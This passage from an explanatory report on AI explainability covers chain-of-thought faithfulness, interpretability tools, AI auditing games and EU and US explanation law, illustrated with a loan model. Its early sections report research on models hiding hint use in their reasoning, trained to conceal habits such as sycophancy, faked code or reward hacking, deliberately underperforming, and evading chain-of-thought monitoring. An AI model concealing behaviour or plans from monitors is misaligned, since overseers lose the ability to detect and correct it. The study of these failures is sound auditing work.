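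Suppose the model switches to B on 200 questions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed anyway. If repeating the questions without the hint produces 20 switches to B, the hint caused about 180. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 54 of those cases, the acknowledgment rate is 54/180, or 30%.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind with several types of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Researchers are still working out how to measure faithfulness, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether existing measures for chains of thought are reliable.

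The bank could add this check to its address-switching test by reading the reasoning wherever the switch changed a recommendation. If the reasoning mentioned only debts, the officers would know not to rely on it. But they would already have learned of the rule from the changed recommendations.

Training can also stop a model from disclosing a behaviour without removing the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models various unwanted behaviours and found that many readily disclosed them when asked. After further training on conversations from which these disclosures had been edited out, the models disclosed the behaviours far less often but still had them. A developer who penalises a model for writing suspicious reasoning runs the same risk as one who penalises a heatmap, because the evidence may disappear while the fault remains.

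### Reading the reasoning for warning signs

An incomplete chain of thought can still help catch misconduct. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that developers should monitor chains of thought, but warned that the opportunity might not last. They argued mainly that a model needs written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough. A model can follow a hint to choose answer B without mentioning the hint, but it would struggle to plan a long, complicated fraud without writing down some of the plan. Monitoring may therefore work fairly well on difficult tasks even if the model scores low in experiments that test whether it mentions hints.

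OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring to study misbehaviour in its internal coding agents. It also reports that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which should make it hard for them to hide a plan. But according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the safety document for OpenAI's newest flagship model, that model is hard to monitor.

Monitoring lets people override individual actions, but it doesn't change the rule behind them. To change the rule, a developer has to collect enough cases of misconduct to see a pattern, retrain the model, and test what it does as well as what it writes.

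### Features inside the network

The activations inside a language model might show what it responds to even when its text does not. A single activation is rarely informative, because it tends to be high for many unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum:

activations ≈ b + f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + ... + fk × dk

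Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern across the layer's activations, and each f shows how strongly that pattern is present. Together they make a feature. The constant b is a baseline. Training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (f1 + f2 + ... + fk)

where no f can be negative. The second term makes it costly to use many features at once. There may be tens of thousands of features in total, but only a few dozen are active at any point in the text. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most. One that responds to bills, regulators and AI companies might get the label "AI regulation".

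Unlike TCAV, a sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing a concept first, so the bank could discover a feature for the district even if nobody suspected the postcode. Somebody still has to recognise that the feature matters, and its label, which is itself a post-hoc explanation based on a sample of passages, may be wrong.

### Auditing a model with a hidden fault

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden fault and others try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the fault was reward hacking, in which a model pursues whatever earns a high score in training instead of what its developers want. Marks's group also trained the model to conceal this objective, but three of the four teams found it.

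This result is encouraging because the teams didn't know in advance what the fault was. But a single game with four teams gives only a rough idea of how often people would succeed, and the researchers can't repeat it with people who already know the answer.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so that researchers can repeat the game and compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available language model, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems. Some versions learned their habit from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from fictional documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit to their habit.

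The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most conditions it also had one additional tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the habit. It succeeded if any guess was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that make the model continue a plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
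| Many prompts that make the model start its answer with set words | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. In each, another language model writes a varied set of prompts, and the investigator sees all the results. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

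One habit was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and no internal tool helped. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then asked the same questions while posing as an employee of different companies, and saw the favouritism.

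For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% across five tools. With the stronger training, internal tools made the investigator slightly less successful on average. Sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model but helped with particular habits. The investigator recognised a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with sparse autoencoders. Two of the prompting tools raised this to 15.

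Altering models to make them more honest misled the investigator during the audit. The altered models often produced false admissions of faults, and the investigator wasted time on them.

Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but missed its significance. In a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tested whether the model's solutions were genuine. Participants in the heatmap experiments had a similar difficulty when they could not name the rule after seeing a correct explanation.

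Guo and colleagues measured this loss of information in a smaller test. They trained one network on comments that included toxic ones and another on comments that did not, and asked a language model, standing in for a human auditor, to tell the networks apart. A perfectly rational auditor could have got nearly all the useful information from the three most important sparse features. The language model's accuracy rose by only two percentage points with three features, and by four with five.

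These tests probably understate what internal evidence can do. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might draw better conclusions from the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a habit planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a network than one that emerges during ordinary training. For now, a bank with a limited budget would probably find more faults by questioning its model in many ways than by examining its internal features.

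### Correcting a model through its internals

People can also use sparse features to change what a model relies on. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted signal from a classifier. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then identified the sparse features that influenced its answers. A person read the passages that activated each feature, judged which features concerned gender, and set those to zero. The classifier became much better at recognising female professors and male nurses.

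This comes closer than most methods to what advocates of explanation promise, because a person found the objectionable part of a learned rule and removed it directly. Most retraining methods need examples in which the unwanted signal is misleading, such as biographies of male nurses, but this method did not. However, everyone already knew that gender was the problem, and the features representing it were easy to recognise. If the bank tried this with the postcode, it would still have to decide whether to remove any feature that represents the local branch.

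Finding where a network holds some information doesn't always show where to change it. Peter Hase and colleagues showed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using facts such as the city where a company has its headquarters. To locate a fact, researchers scramble the company's name in the input so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the right answer. The layer found this way is not always the best one to edit.

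Hase and colleagues edited the weights in different layers and checked whether the model gave the new answer. Knowing which layer best restored a fact barely helped them predict which layer would be best to edit. An edit could work well in a layer that seemed to have little to do with the fact. A developer who wants to change what a model has learned would therefore have to try edits in several layers and test each one.

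## What the law requires to be explained

A company that chooses what to explain can leave out the rules people are most likely to object to. Several laws limit that choice. For the refused loan applicant, the main ones are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the EU's AI Act of 2024, and the US rules on refusing credit.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

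Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made without human involvement if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company can still decide this way if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

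A person can't easily contest a decision without knowing how the company reached it. Articles 13 and 14 therefore require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" around the time it obtains the data. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request the same information later, and the company normally has a month to reply.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a bank to avoid these requirements by having a loan officer sign off every refusal. The case concerned the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The company that calculates the score can then owe the applicant an explanation, even though the lender refused the loan. But if the officer really weighs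 the score against other evidence, the decision probably falls outside Article 22.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in its non-binding preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" under Article 15(1)(h).

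The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, even though she had been refused because the assessment found her unable to afford €10 a month.

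The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more. Dun & Bradstreet argued that the rest was a trade secret, and in October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against it. The company provided nothing further, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, and the judges asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

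They had already consulted an expert, who thought CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that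 Wachter and colleagues proposed.

In the two-feature loan model, the refused applicant would have got the loan if she had either had low debts or lived outside the district. A bank that told her only about the debts would probably break the law, because she could not tell that it had also used her address.

The Court insisted on an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement that a post-hoc explanation naming the wrong reason would not meet. However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list, which would have helped CK check the company's answer herself. She may therefore need a regulator or a court to find out whether she has received the true explanation she has a right to.

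Trade secrets get similar treatment. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. Leaving the decision to a regulator or court seems a reasonable compromise, because the firm can no longer decide the matter by itself and competitors don't automatically see its formula.

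Even so, this judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling. The national court still has to decide the case, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The law may also change again. According to the law firm Freshfields, a separate package on data and cybersecurity is still under negotiation, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

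The AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. Its main duties to explain apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions covering, among other things, the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. If the bank buys its loan model from a supplier, the bank should therefore learn a good deal about how the model performs, but not necessarily that the model deducts 40 points for a postcode.

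Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The loan officer can therefore approve an applicant despite her score, but Article 14 doesn't entitle the officer to have the deduction removed.

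Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took a real part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

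### Which dates now apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit, employment and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

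Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the Omnibus did not postpone it, so it applies from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But it may have little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

The transitional rules create another obstacle. The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly after it. Read literally, this covers every credit model a bank uses today, and it exempts the bank from Article 86 as well as from the postponed duties. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the legislators could have expressly postponed Article 86 and didn't.

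The exemption could also discourage corrections. A bank that redesigns its old model to remove the postcode might have to comply with the whole Act, but it may never have to give an Article 86 explanation for the model if it leaves it alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but private lenders have no final deadline. The applicant's GDPR rights apply in the meantime.

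### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the duty falls only on providers, because the bias occurs where people use the system. The causes of the bias include how an organisation runs its oversight and what motivates its staff, neither of which the provider controls.

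Awareness is also a weak requirement. An officer who completes a course on automation bias and then accepts every refusal may still be aware of the bias, as the Act requires. The experiments on overreliance give little reason to expect that awareness alone would prevent it.

To show that officers were deferring too much, a regulator would need to know what the officers should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this will be difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions. The researchers in the word-puzzle experiment, by contrast, knew the right answer to every question.

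Suppose a bank's officers would refuse 60 of 200 applicants on their own, but refuse 90 after seeing a model's recommendations. The model has clearly influenced them, but whether they relied on it too much depends partly on whether the 30 additional applicants they refused would have repaid. Nobody finds out, because those applicants never get the loans.

The bank could lend to all 30 as an experiment. If four of them defaulted, the default rate would be about 13%, below the 15% the bank is willing to accept. That would suggest that the officers had been too ready to follow the model, but it would not show which refusals were mistakes. And if the officers object to the model because they think it is unfair to use postcodes, repayment records can't settle whether they are right.

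A more practical test would be to give officers invented applications with obvious errors, such as an income with a digit missing, and count how many they catch. This would show whether they were paying attention, though a careful officer could catch every missing digit and still accept the postcode deduction. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias directly instead of requiring only awareness of it.

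### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give reasons for refusing an application. The lender must notify the applicant of the refusal, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

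This duty covers refusals by people as well as by models, so a US lender can't avoid it by adding a human to the process. It has no exception for models that are hard to explain. In these respects it is broader than Article 22, but the explanation can contain very little detail. Lenders generally list no more than four reasons, often in standard phrases such as "balances too high compared to credit limits". The official commentary does not require them to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

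The limit of four reasons can exclude the one that decided the outcome. Suppose the lender ranks reasons by SHAP, which attributed only 15 points to the postcode in the earlier example, although a change of address would have added 40. If four other features each have an attribution of 20 points, the postcode comes fifth and the notice omits it. The applicant may spend a year working on the four listed reasons without learning that a different address would have got her the loan.

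### Who gains power over the rule

In the table, the dates for the AI Act are those for credit models.

| Duty | Who must explain what | When | What the recipient can do | Power over the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 to 15 | The company tells the person how it uses their data in automated decisions | Around collection, and on request | Understand the decision and prepare a challenge | None directly |
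| GDPR Article 22 | The company must let the person contest certain automated decisions | After the decision | Have a human reconsider it | None directly |
| AI Act Article 13 | The provider tells the deployer how to use the system and what its limits are | With the system, from December 2027 | Use it differently or choose another | Indirect, as a customer |
| AI Act Article 14 | The provider makes the system understandable to its overseers | During use, from December 2027 | Reverse an output or stop the system | Can suspend the rule but not change it |
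| AI Act Article 86 | The deployer tells the affected person what part the system played | On request, formally from August 2026 | Decide whether to challenge the decision | None directly |
| US Regulation B | The lender tells the applicant the principal reasons for refusal | Normally within 30 days | Correct errors, reapply or sue | None directly |

None of these duties gives the refused applicant a right to have the postcode deduction removed for everyone. If she contests her refusal successfully, the reviewer overrides the model in her case only.

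The provider can change the rule. A bank that bought the model may be reluctant to change the rule itself, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties under the AI Act. A data protection authority can order a company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, or ban the processing. Courts can find that a rule discriminates unlawfully.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and explanations of them, and order companies to comply. These powers apply only to AI systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for ordinary loan models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*,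 several countries had yet to appoint their authorities in the summer of 2026.

An individual challenge can still have wider effects. The Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case binds other national courts that face a similar issue, so it affects companies she has never dealt with. The ruling changed what those companies have to explain but did not change how they may score people.

Some evidence also suggests that having to explain decisions leads firms to change their rules. Some of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer had been removing odd patterns from credit models because US lenders must explain refusals. Supporters of explanation rights hope for this pressure, but the data scientists may sometimes have removed an accurate and fair pattern because it was awkward to explain.

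### Individual rights and audits

Some philosophers argue that an applicant deserves reasons even for a correct refusal, so the argument for individual rights does not depend entirely on changing rules. An applicant may also notice a mistake that nobody else is looking for, as CK did when her good score didn't match the refusal. A comparison of approval rates across thousands of customers would probably have missed that mistake.

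But individuals are badly placed to detect a general rule. Suppose the bank refuses 300 people from the district in a year and 2% of them ask why. Six people then learn about their own cases, but unless they compare notes, none of them knows how the bank treats the district. An auditor who runs the address-switching test can measure the deduction within a day and can compare error rates between groups.

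Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people harmed by an automated decision mostly want someone to act, and that a right to an explanation is unlikely to give them this. They suggest that auditors who examine a system's inputs and outputs from outside could be more effective. But an auditor, like a refused applicant, still depends on the bank or a regulator to act.

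Audits for discrimination also need data that many firms don't have. The bank can't compare approval rates by ethnicity if it has never recorded anyone's ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added through the Omnibus, exceptionally allows companies to process this sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

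From the postponed dates, providers of high-risk systems will have to check for bias. Article 4a only permits a bank that uses somebody else's model to do so, and expressly creates no duty. The bank may therefore never run the test that would reveal the deduction unless a regulator asks for it or enough refused applicants complain about the same postcode.

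## Explanation in repeated design cycles

A refused applicant who learns about the postcode deduction can complain, but her complaint will change the model only if the bank has a routine for handling complaints. Designers of interactive products have long worked in cycles of building something, watching people use it and revising it. A bank could treat its loan model the same way, but it would then need explanations at several points in the cycle, for several people besides the applicant.

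### Values intended and values realised

Value sensitive design is a method for building human values into technology from the start. Designers identify the people a system will affect, including those who never use it, ask what matters to them, and check how technical choices help or harm those things. For the loan model, they would talk to shopkeepers in the district as well as applicants, since residents who can't borrow may spend less. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) call the method established but argue that it needs to be modified somewhat for AI, especially machine learning.

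Designers can't foresee everything a learning system will do. Van de Poel writes in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that AI systems are harder to control than traditional systems and more prone to unintended consequences, because they learn and evolve.

Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, distinguishes the values designers intend, those a system embodies and those its use realises. A system embodies a value if its designers built it for that value and, as a result, proper use promotes that value. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety from flooding. A bread knife doesn't embody killing, even though people can kill with it, because nobody designed it for that.

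When the results differ from what the designers intended, the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the bank intended to treat applicants from every district equally, but residents of one district get fewer loans than similar applicants elsewhere. If the model scores them fairly and loan officers refuse them anyway, the bank should change how officers use the scores. If the model deducts points for the postcode, the bank has to redesign the model. And if nobody at the bank considered whether applicants should be penalised for their neighbours' defaults, it first has to decide what it values. An explanation of the model helps the bank tell these cases apart.

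By van de Poel's definition, the loan model does not embody discrimination, because nobody designed it to discriminate. The applicant still loses 40 points, so the bank has to examine results as well as intentions. A system that keeps learning can also lose a value it once embodied, so van de Poel recommends monitoring and redesigning it for as long as people use it.

The values can change too. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) gives the example of explainability itself, which people came to articulate as a value in response to opaque machine learning. A bank's list of values may therefore go out of date even if its model stays the same.

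### One cycle, stage by stage

*Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes contestability as a quality of systems that stay open and responsive to disputes throughout their life cycle. Contestability by design means planning for those disputes from the start, instead of adding a complaints form after release.

| Stage | Explanation needed, and for whom | What would count as failure |
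|---|---|---|
| Identify the people affected and their values | What the system will decide and from which data, for applicants, residents and staff | A group first hears of the system when it refuses one of them |
| Write requirements | How each test follows from a value, for developers and the people who hold the value | Two readers disagree about whether a result passes |
| Choose a model form | How people could change a rule in each kind of model, for the managers who choose | Nobody can remove a rule without replacing the model |
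| Explain and test | The model's general rules, for reviewers; the reasons for single decisions, for officers and applicants | Reviewers miss a planted rule |
| Record objections | Why the bank refused and what would have changed the result, for the applicant | The record describes the case but not the rule |
| Decide who rules on them | The rule's effects on each group, and the alternatives, for people with authority | The people who decide can only make recommendations |
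| Change the model | Where the rule comes from, for developers | The rule survives through another feature |
| Retest | Results before and after, for those who ordered the change | A test that the old model passed now fails |
| Release | What changed and who may reapply, for staff and past applicants | People refused under the old rule never hear of the change |
| Monitor | Trends in scores, overrides and objections, for a named manager | An alarm sounds and nobody has to act on it |

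Yurrita and colleagues, who build on value sensitive design, arrange values in a circle to show which are likely to conflict at the first stage. Related values are side by side and competing ones are on opposite sides. Privacy, for example, is close to security and opposite explainability. The circle can help the bank anticipate conflicts, but it won't resolve them. The researchers then break each value down into criteria and into things that people can look for, such as a measurement, a working practice or a visible cue in the interface.

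The choice of model form limits how easily people can correct a rule later, but the bank can also design the software around the model to handle failures. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, note that an architect can design an AI component so that people can switch it off during use, or restrict it to suggesting decisions rather than making them.

When the bank tests its explanations, it needs to know which effects it is testing for. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) separates several possible effects. An explanation may satisfy users, improve their understanding, help them trust the system only where they should, or improve the results they get with it. A good explanation may therefore lower trust, if officers learn from it that the model is poor at judging self-employed applicants. The paper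 also cites a study of simulated medical diagnosis in which explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

Objections are easy to lose. If a clerk files six complaints about the postcode as six unrelated refusals, nobody will see that they concern one rule. Microsoft's guidance on letting users correct AI systems lists other common failures: users don't know that they can make corrections, can't work out how, or wait too long to see an effect. It also warns that repeated correction can be more work for users than doing the task themselves. A loan officer who has to override the same deduction hundreds of times a year has this problem.

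Much of the research on contestability holds that someone who objects to a decision needs a justification as well as an explanation, and a discussion with someone who can change the outcome. It also recommends letting groups object together, because harm may result from belonging to a group. These proposals seem sensible, but Alfrink and colleagues point out that researchers have evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners.

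### Requirements that a system can fail

"The system shall be explainable" is a common kind of requirement, and no test could show that a system has failed it. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck try to improve on such requirements. The practitioners worked on a real driver-assistance feature and used established techniques to collect, write down and check requirements.

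The study's participants disagreed from the start about what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions, they drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety. They were unsure how to make their requirements measurable, and when checking them, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help a user. The study is small and its results are preliminary, but it shows how an early ambiguity can persist through every later stage.

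*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reported on a day-long workshop where academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers tried to develop a shared language for explainability. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) still found no standard practice for working out which explanations users need. Some users also want to control when they get an explanation.

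Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, propose a way to derive a test from a value. People first agree on a norm that counts as respecting the value in a particular context, then turn that norm into limits on the system's inputs and outputs.

Their example is a system that decides on mortgages, where fairness could mean at least three things: that the bank and the customer share the risk acceptably, that customers in comparable situations get the same decision, or that the bank does not change its policy drastically overnight. Each meaning leads to a different test. Removing the postcode deduction would help with equal treatment, but removing it without warning might fall short on stability.

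Because the tests use only inputs and outputs, the bank could run them on a model it can't look inside. But Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that some norms are much easier to build into a system than to monitor. A system that passes has also met only one interpretation of the value, and someone with a different interpretation may still object.

The bank might rewrite its own requirements as follows.

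| Vague requirement | Testable requirement |
|---|---|
| The system shall be explainable | Reviewers who don't know about a planted rule find it in at least 8 of 10 trials |
| Applicants shall understand refusals | After reading the letter, at least 16 of 20 refused applicants can correctly say whether a given change would have got them the loan |
| The model shall treat districts fairly | Residents of any district lose on average no more than 5 points compared with applicants elsewhere who have the same income, debts and repayment history |
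| The bank shall be able to correct the model | Developers deliver a retested model within 60 days of an order to change it |

In each trial for the planted-rule requirement, a developer adds an objectionable rule to a copy of the model, such as a deduction for customers of a particular lender. A reviewer then has two hours with the explanations, and succeeds by naming the feature the rule uses and the direction of its effect. Each trial needs a new reviewer, because someone who has found one planted rule will look for another.

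A reviewer who called every feature suspicious would always succeed, so the bank should mix in copies without a planted rule and limit the number of false alarms. It should also investigate those alarms, since the reviewer may have found a bad rule that training produced.

Ten trials measure the reviewers' detection rate only roughly. Reviewers who find half of all planted rules on average still have a 5% chance of passing the test by finding at least eight out of ten. If they find 80% on average, they will fail about a third of the time. To pass reliably (93% of the time), they need a true rate of about 90%. Even then, the result applies only to rules like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than those a model learns from its data.

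### A worked cycle for the loan model

All the figures in this example are invented. A refused applicant reads that she scored 580 and would have scored 620 at an address outside the district. She objects that new firms have taken over the closed employer's site and that most of her neighbours arrived after the closure. The clerk files her objection under the postcode rule. It is the fifth objection to that rule in three months, and the bank's policy is to send a rule to a panel after five objections.

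The panel consists of the head of lending, a risk manager, a data scientist and two customers, one of them from the district. It must rule within 30 days, and it can order a change. The letter gave the applicant enough information to object, but the panel needs more. The data scientist reports that the deduction alone caused 200 refusals last year, and that the bank cannot tell whether the district has recovered, because it has too few recent loans there.

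The risk manager wants to keep the deduction until there is evidence against it. The resident replies that the bank can't get that evidence while the deduction is in force. The panel votes three to two to suspend the deduction for a year, during which the bank scores residents as if they lived elsewhere. The panel also agrees in advance to abolish the deduction if clearly fewer than 15% of the additional borrowers default.

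Over the year, 200 people get loans that the deduction would have denied them. The loans run for 12 months, and the panel extends the suspension until the last of them has ended. Sixteen borrowers (8%) default. With a group this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%, and even the top of that range is below the limit. The panel orders the developers to remove the deduction permanently and sets the test limits before they start work, so that nobody can adjust the limits to fit the results.

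The developers try three versions. They estimate defaults from past loans, including the 200 new ones.

| Test | Limit | Old model | Postcode deleted | Postcode and branch deleted | Both used in training, then held constant in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average points lost by residents compared with similar applicants | 5 | 40 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Most points lost on average in any other district | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
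| Defaults among approved applicants | 6.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Planted rules found | At least 8 of 10 | 8 | Not tested | Not tested | 9 |

Deleting the postcode barely helps, because the model deducts the points for the local branch instead. When the developers delete the branch as well, residents score almost the same as similar people elsewhere. But the retrained model relies more on the applicant's previous lender, and people in another district lose 9 points because many of them used the same credit union. A developer who checked only the original complaint would have missed this loss and released the model.

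A regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, catches this. Only the last version passes every test. The old model had also passed the planted-rule test. Its reviewers had even listed the postcode deduction among its rules, but they thought it reflected ordinary local credit risk.

When it releases the model, the bank writes to the people whom the deduction excluded in the year before the suspension and invites them to reapply. It keeps the objection, the panel's reasons and the test results together, much as GAM Changer keeps a note with every edit. From then on, the bank runs the district tests every month and after each retraining, and a named manager must withdraw the model if any district exceeds the limit in two consecutive tests.

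### How organisations use explanations

The available studies suggest that few organisations work like this. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the others described how their organisations used them. The most common users were the engineers who built the models, mostly to find faults before release. Explanations seldom reached the people affected by the decisions.

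None of the interviewees reported using global explanations in a deployed system, although some had studied them in research. Without such explanations, the interviewees are poorly equipped to change a rule. However, the study deliberately focused on local methods, so it may have missed some global ones.

One financial organisation gave feature attributions to its loan officers and judged the method by completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the right total. SHAP's attributions always do, so an organisation that used SHAP could pass this check even if none of its officers understood the explanations.

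Many organisations tried to minimise the difference between a model's explanations and experts' intuition. Engineers who examine the model when the two differ have a good way to find spurious signals. But if they instead look for a method whose explanations match the experts' intuition, they may hide a bad rule that a more faithful method would have revealed.

A later survey found similar problems. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project with explanations. Eighteen had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten cited rigorous research behind it. Only four had run a user study. Eight had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not checked. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and 15 did not know how to check their quality.

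Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that the field lacks ways to turn them into feedback. Their survey supports the second conclusion better than the first, since 26 of the 34 respondents found explanations moderately or significantly helpful. However, people who liked explanations may have been more willing to respond. An engineer can also learn something useful from an explanation without having a procedure for acting on it.

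Explainability research may be contributing to the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but such errors could not explain so large a gap between them.

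The later stages of the cycle receive even less attention. Lu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at one research institute in 2021 and found that teams often assessed ethical risks once and then forgot about them. Teams either left out ethical requirements or stated them as broad aims that nobody could verify. Transparency and explainability came up in 18 interviews, and contestability in eight.

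One interviewee saw no need for explanations once a system worked "most of the time", and did not think its performance in ten years was the team's concern. Many others wanted continuous monitoring after release but had little guidance on how to do it. These interviewees were mainly researchers, who may have less to do with a finished system than a bank's staff would.

### What the standards add

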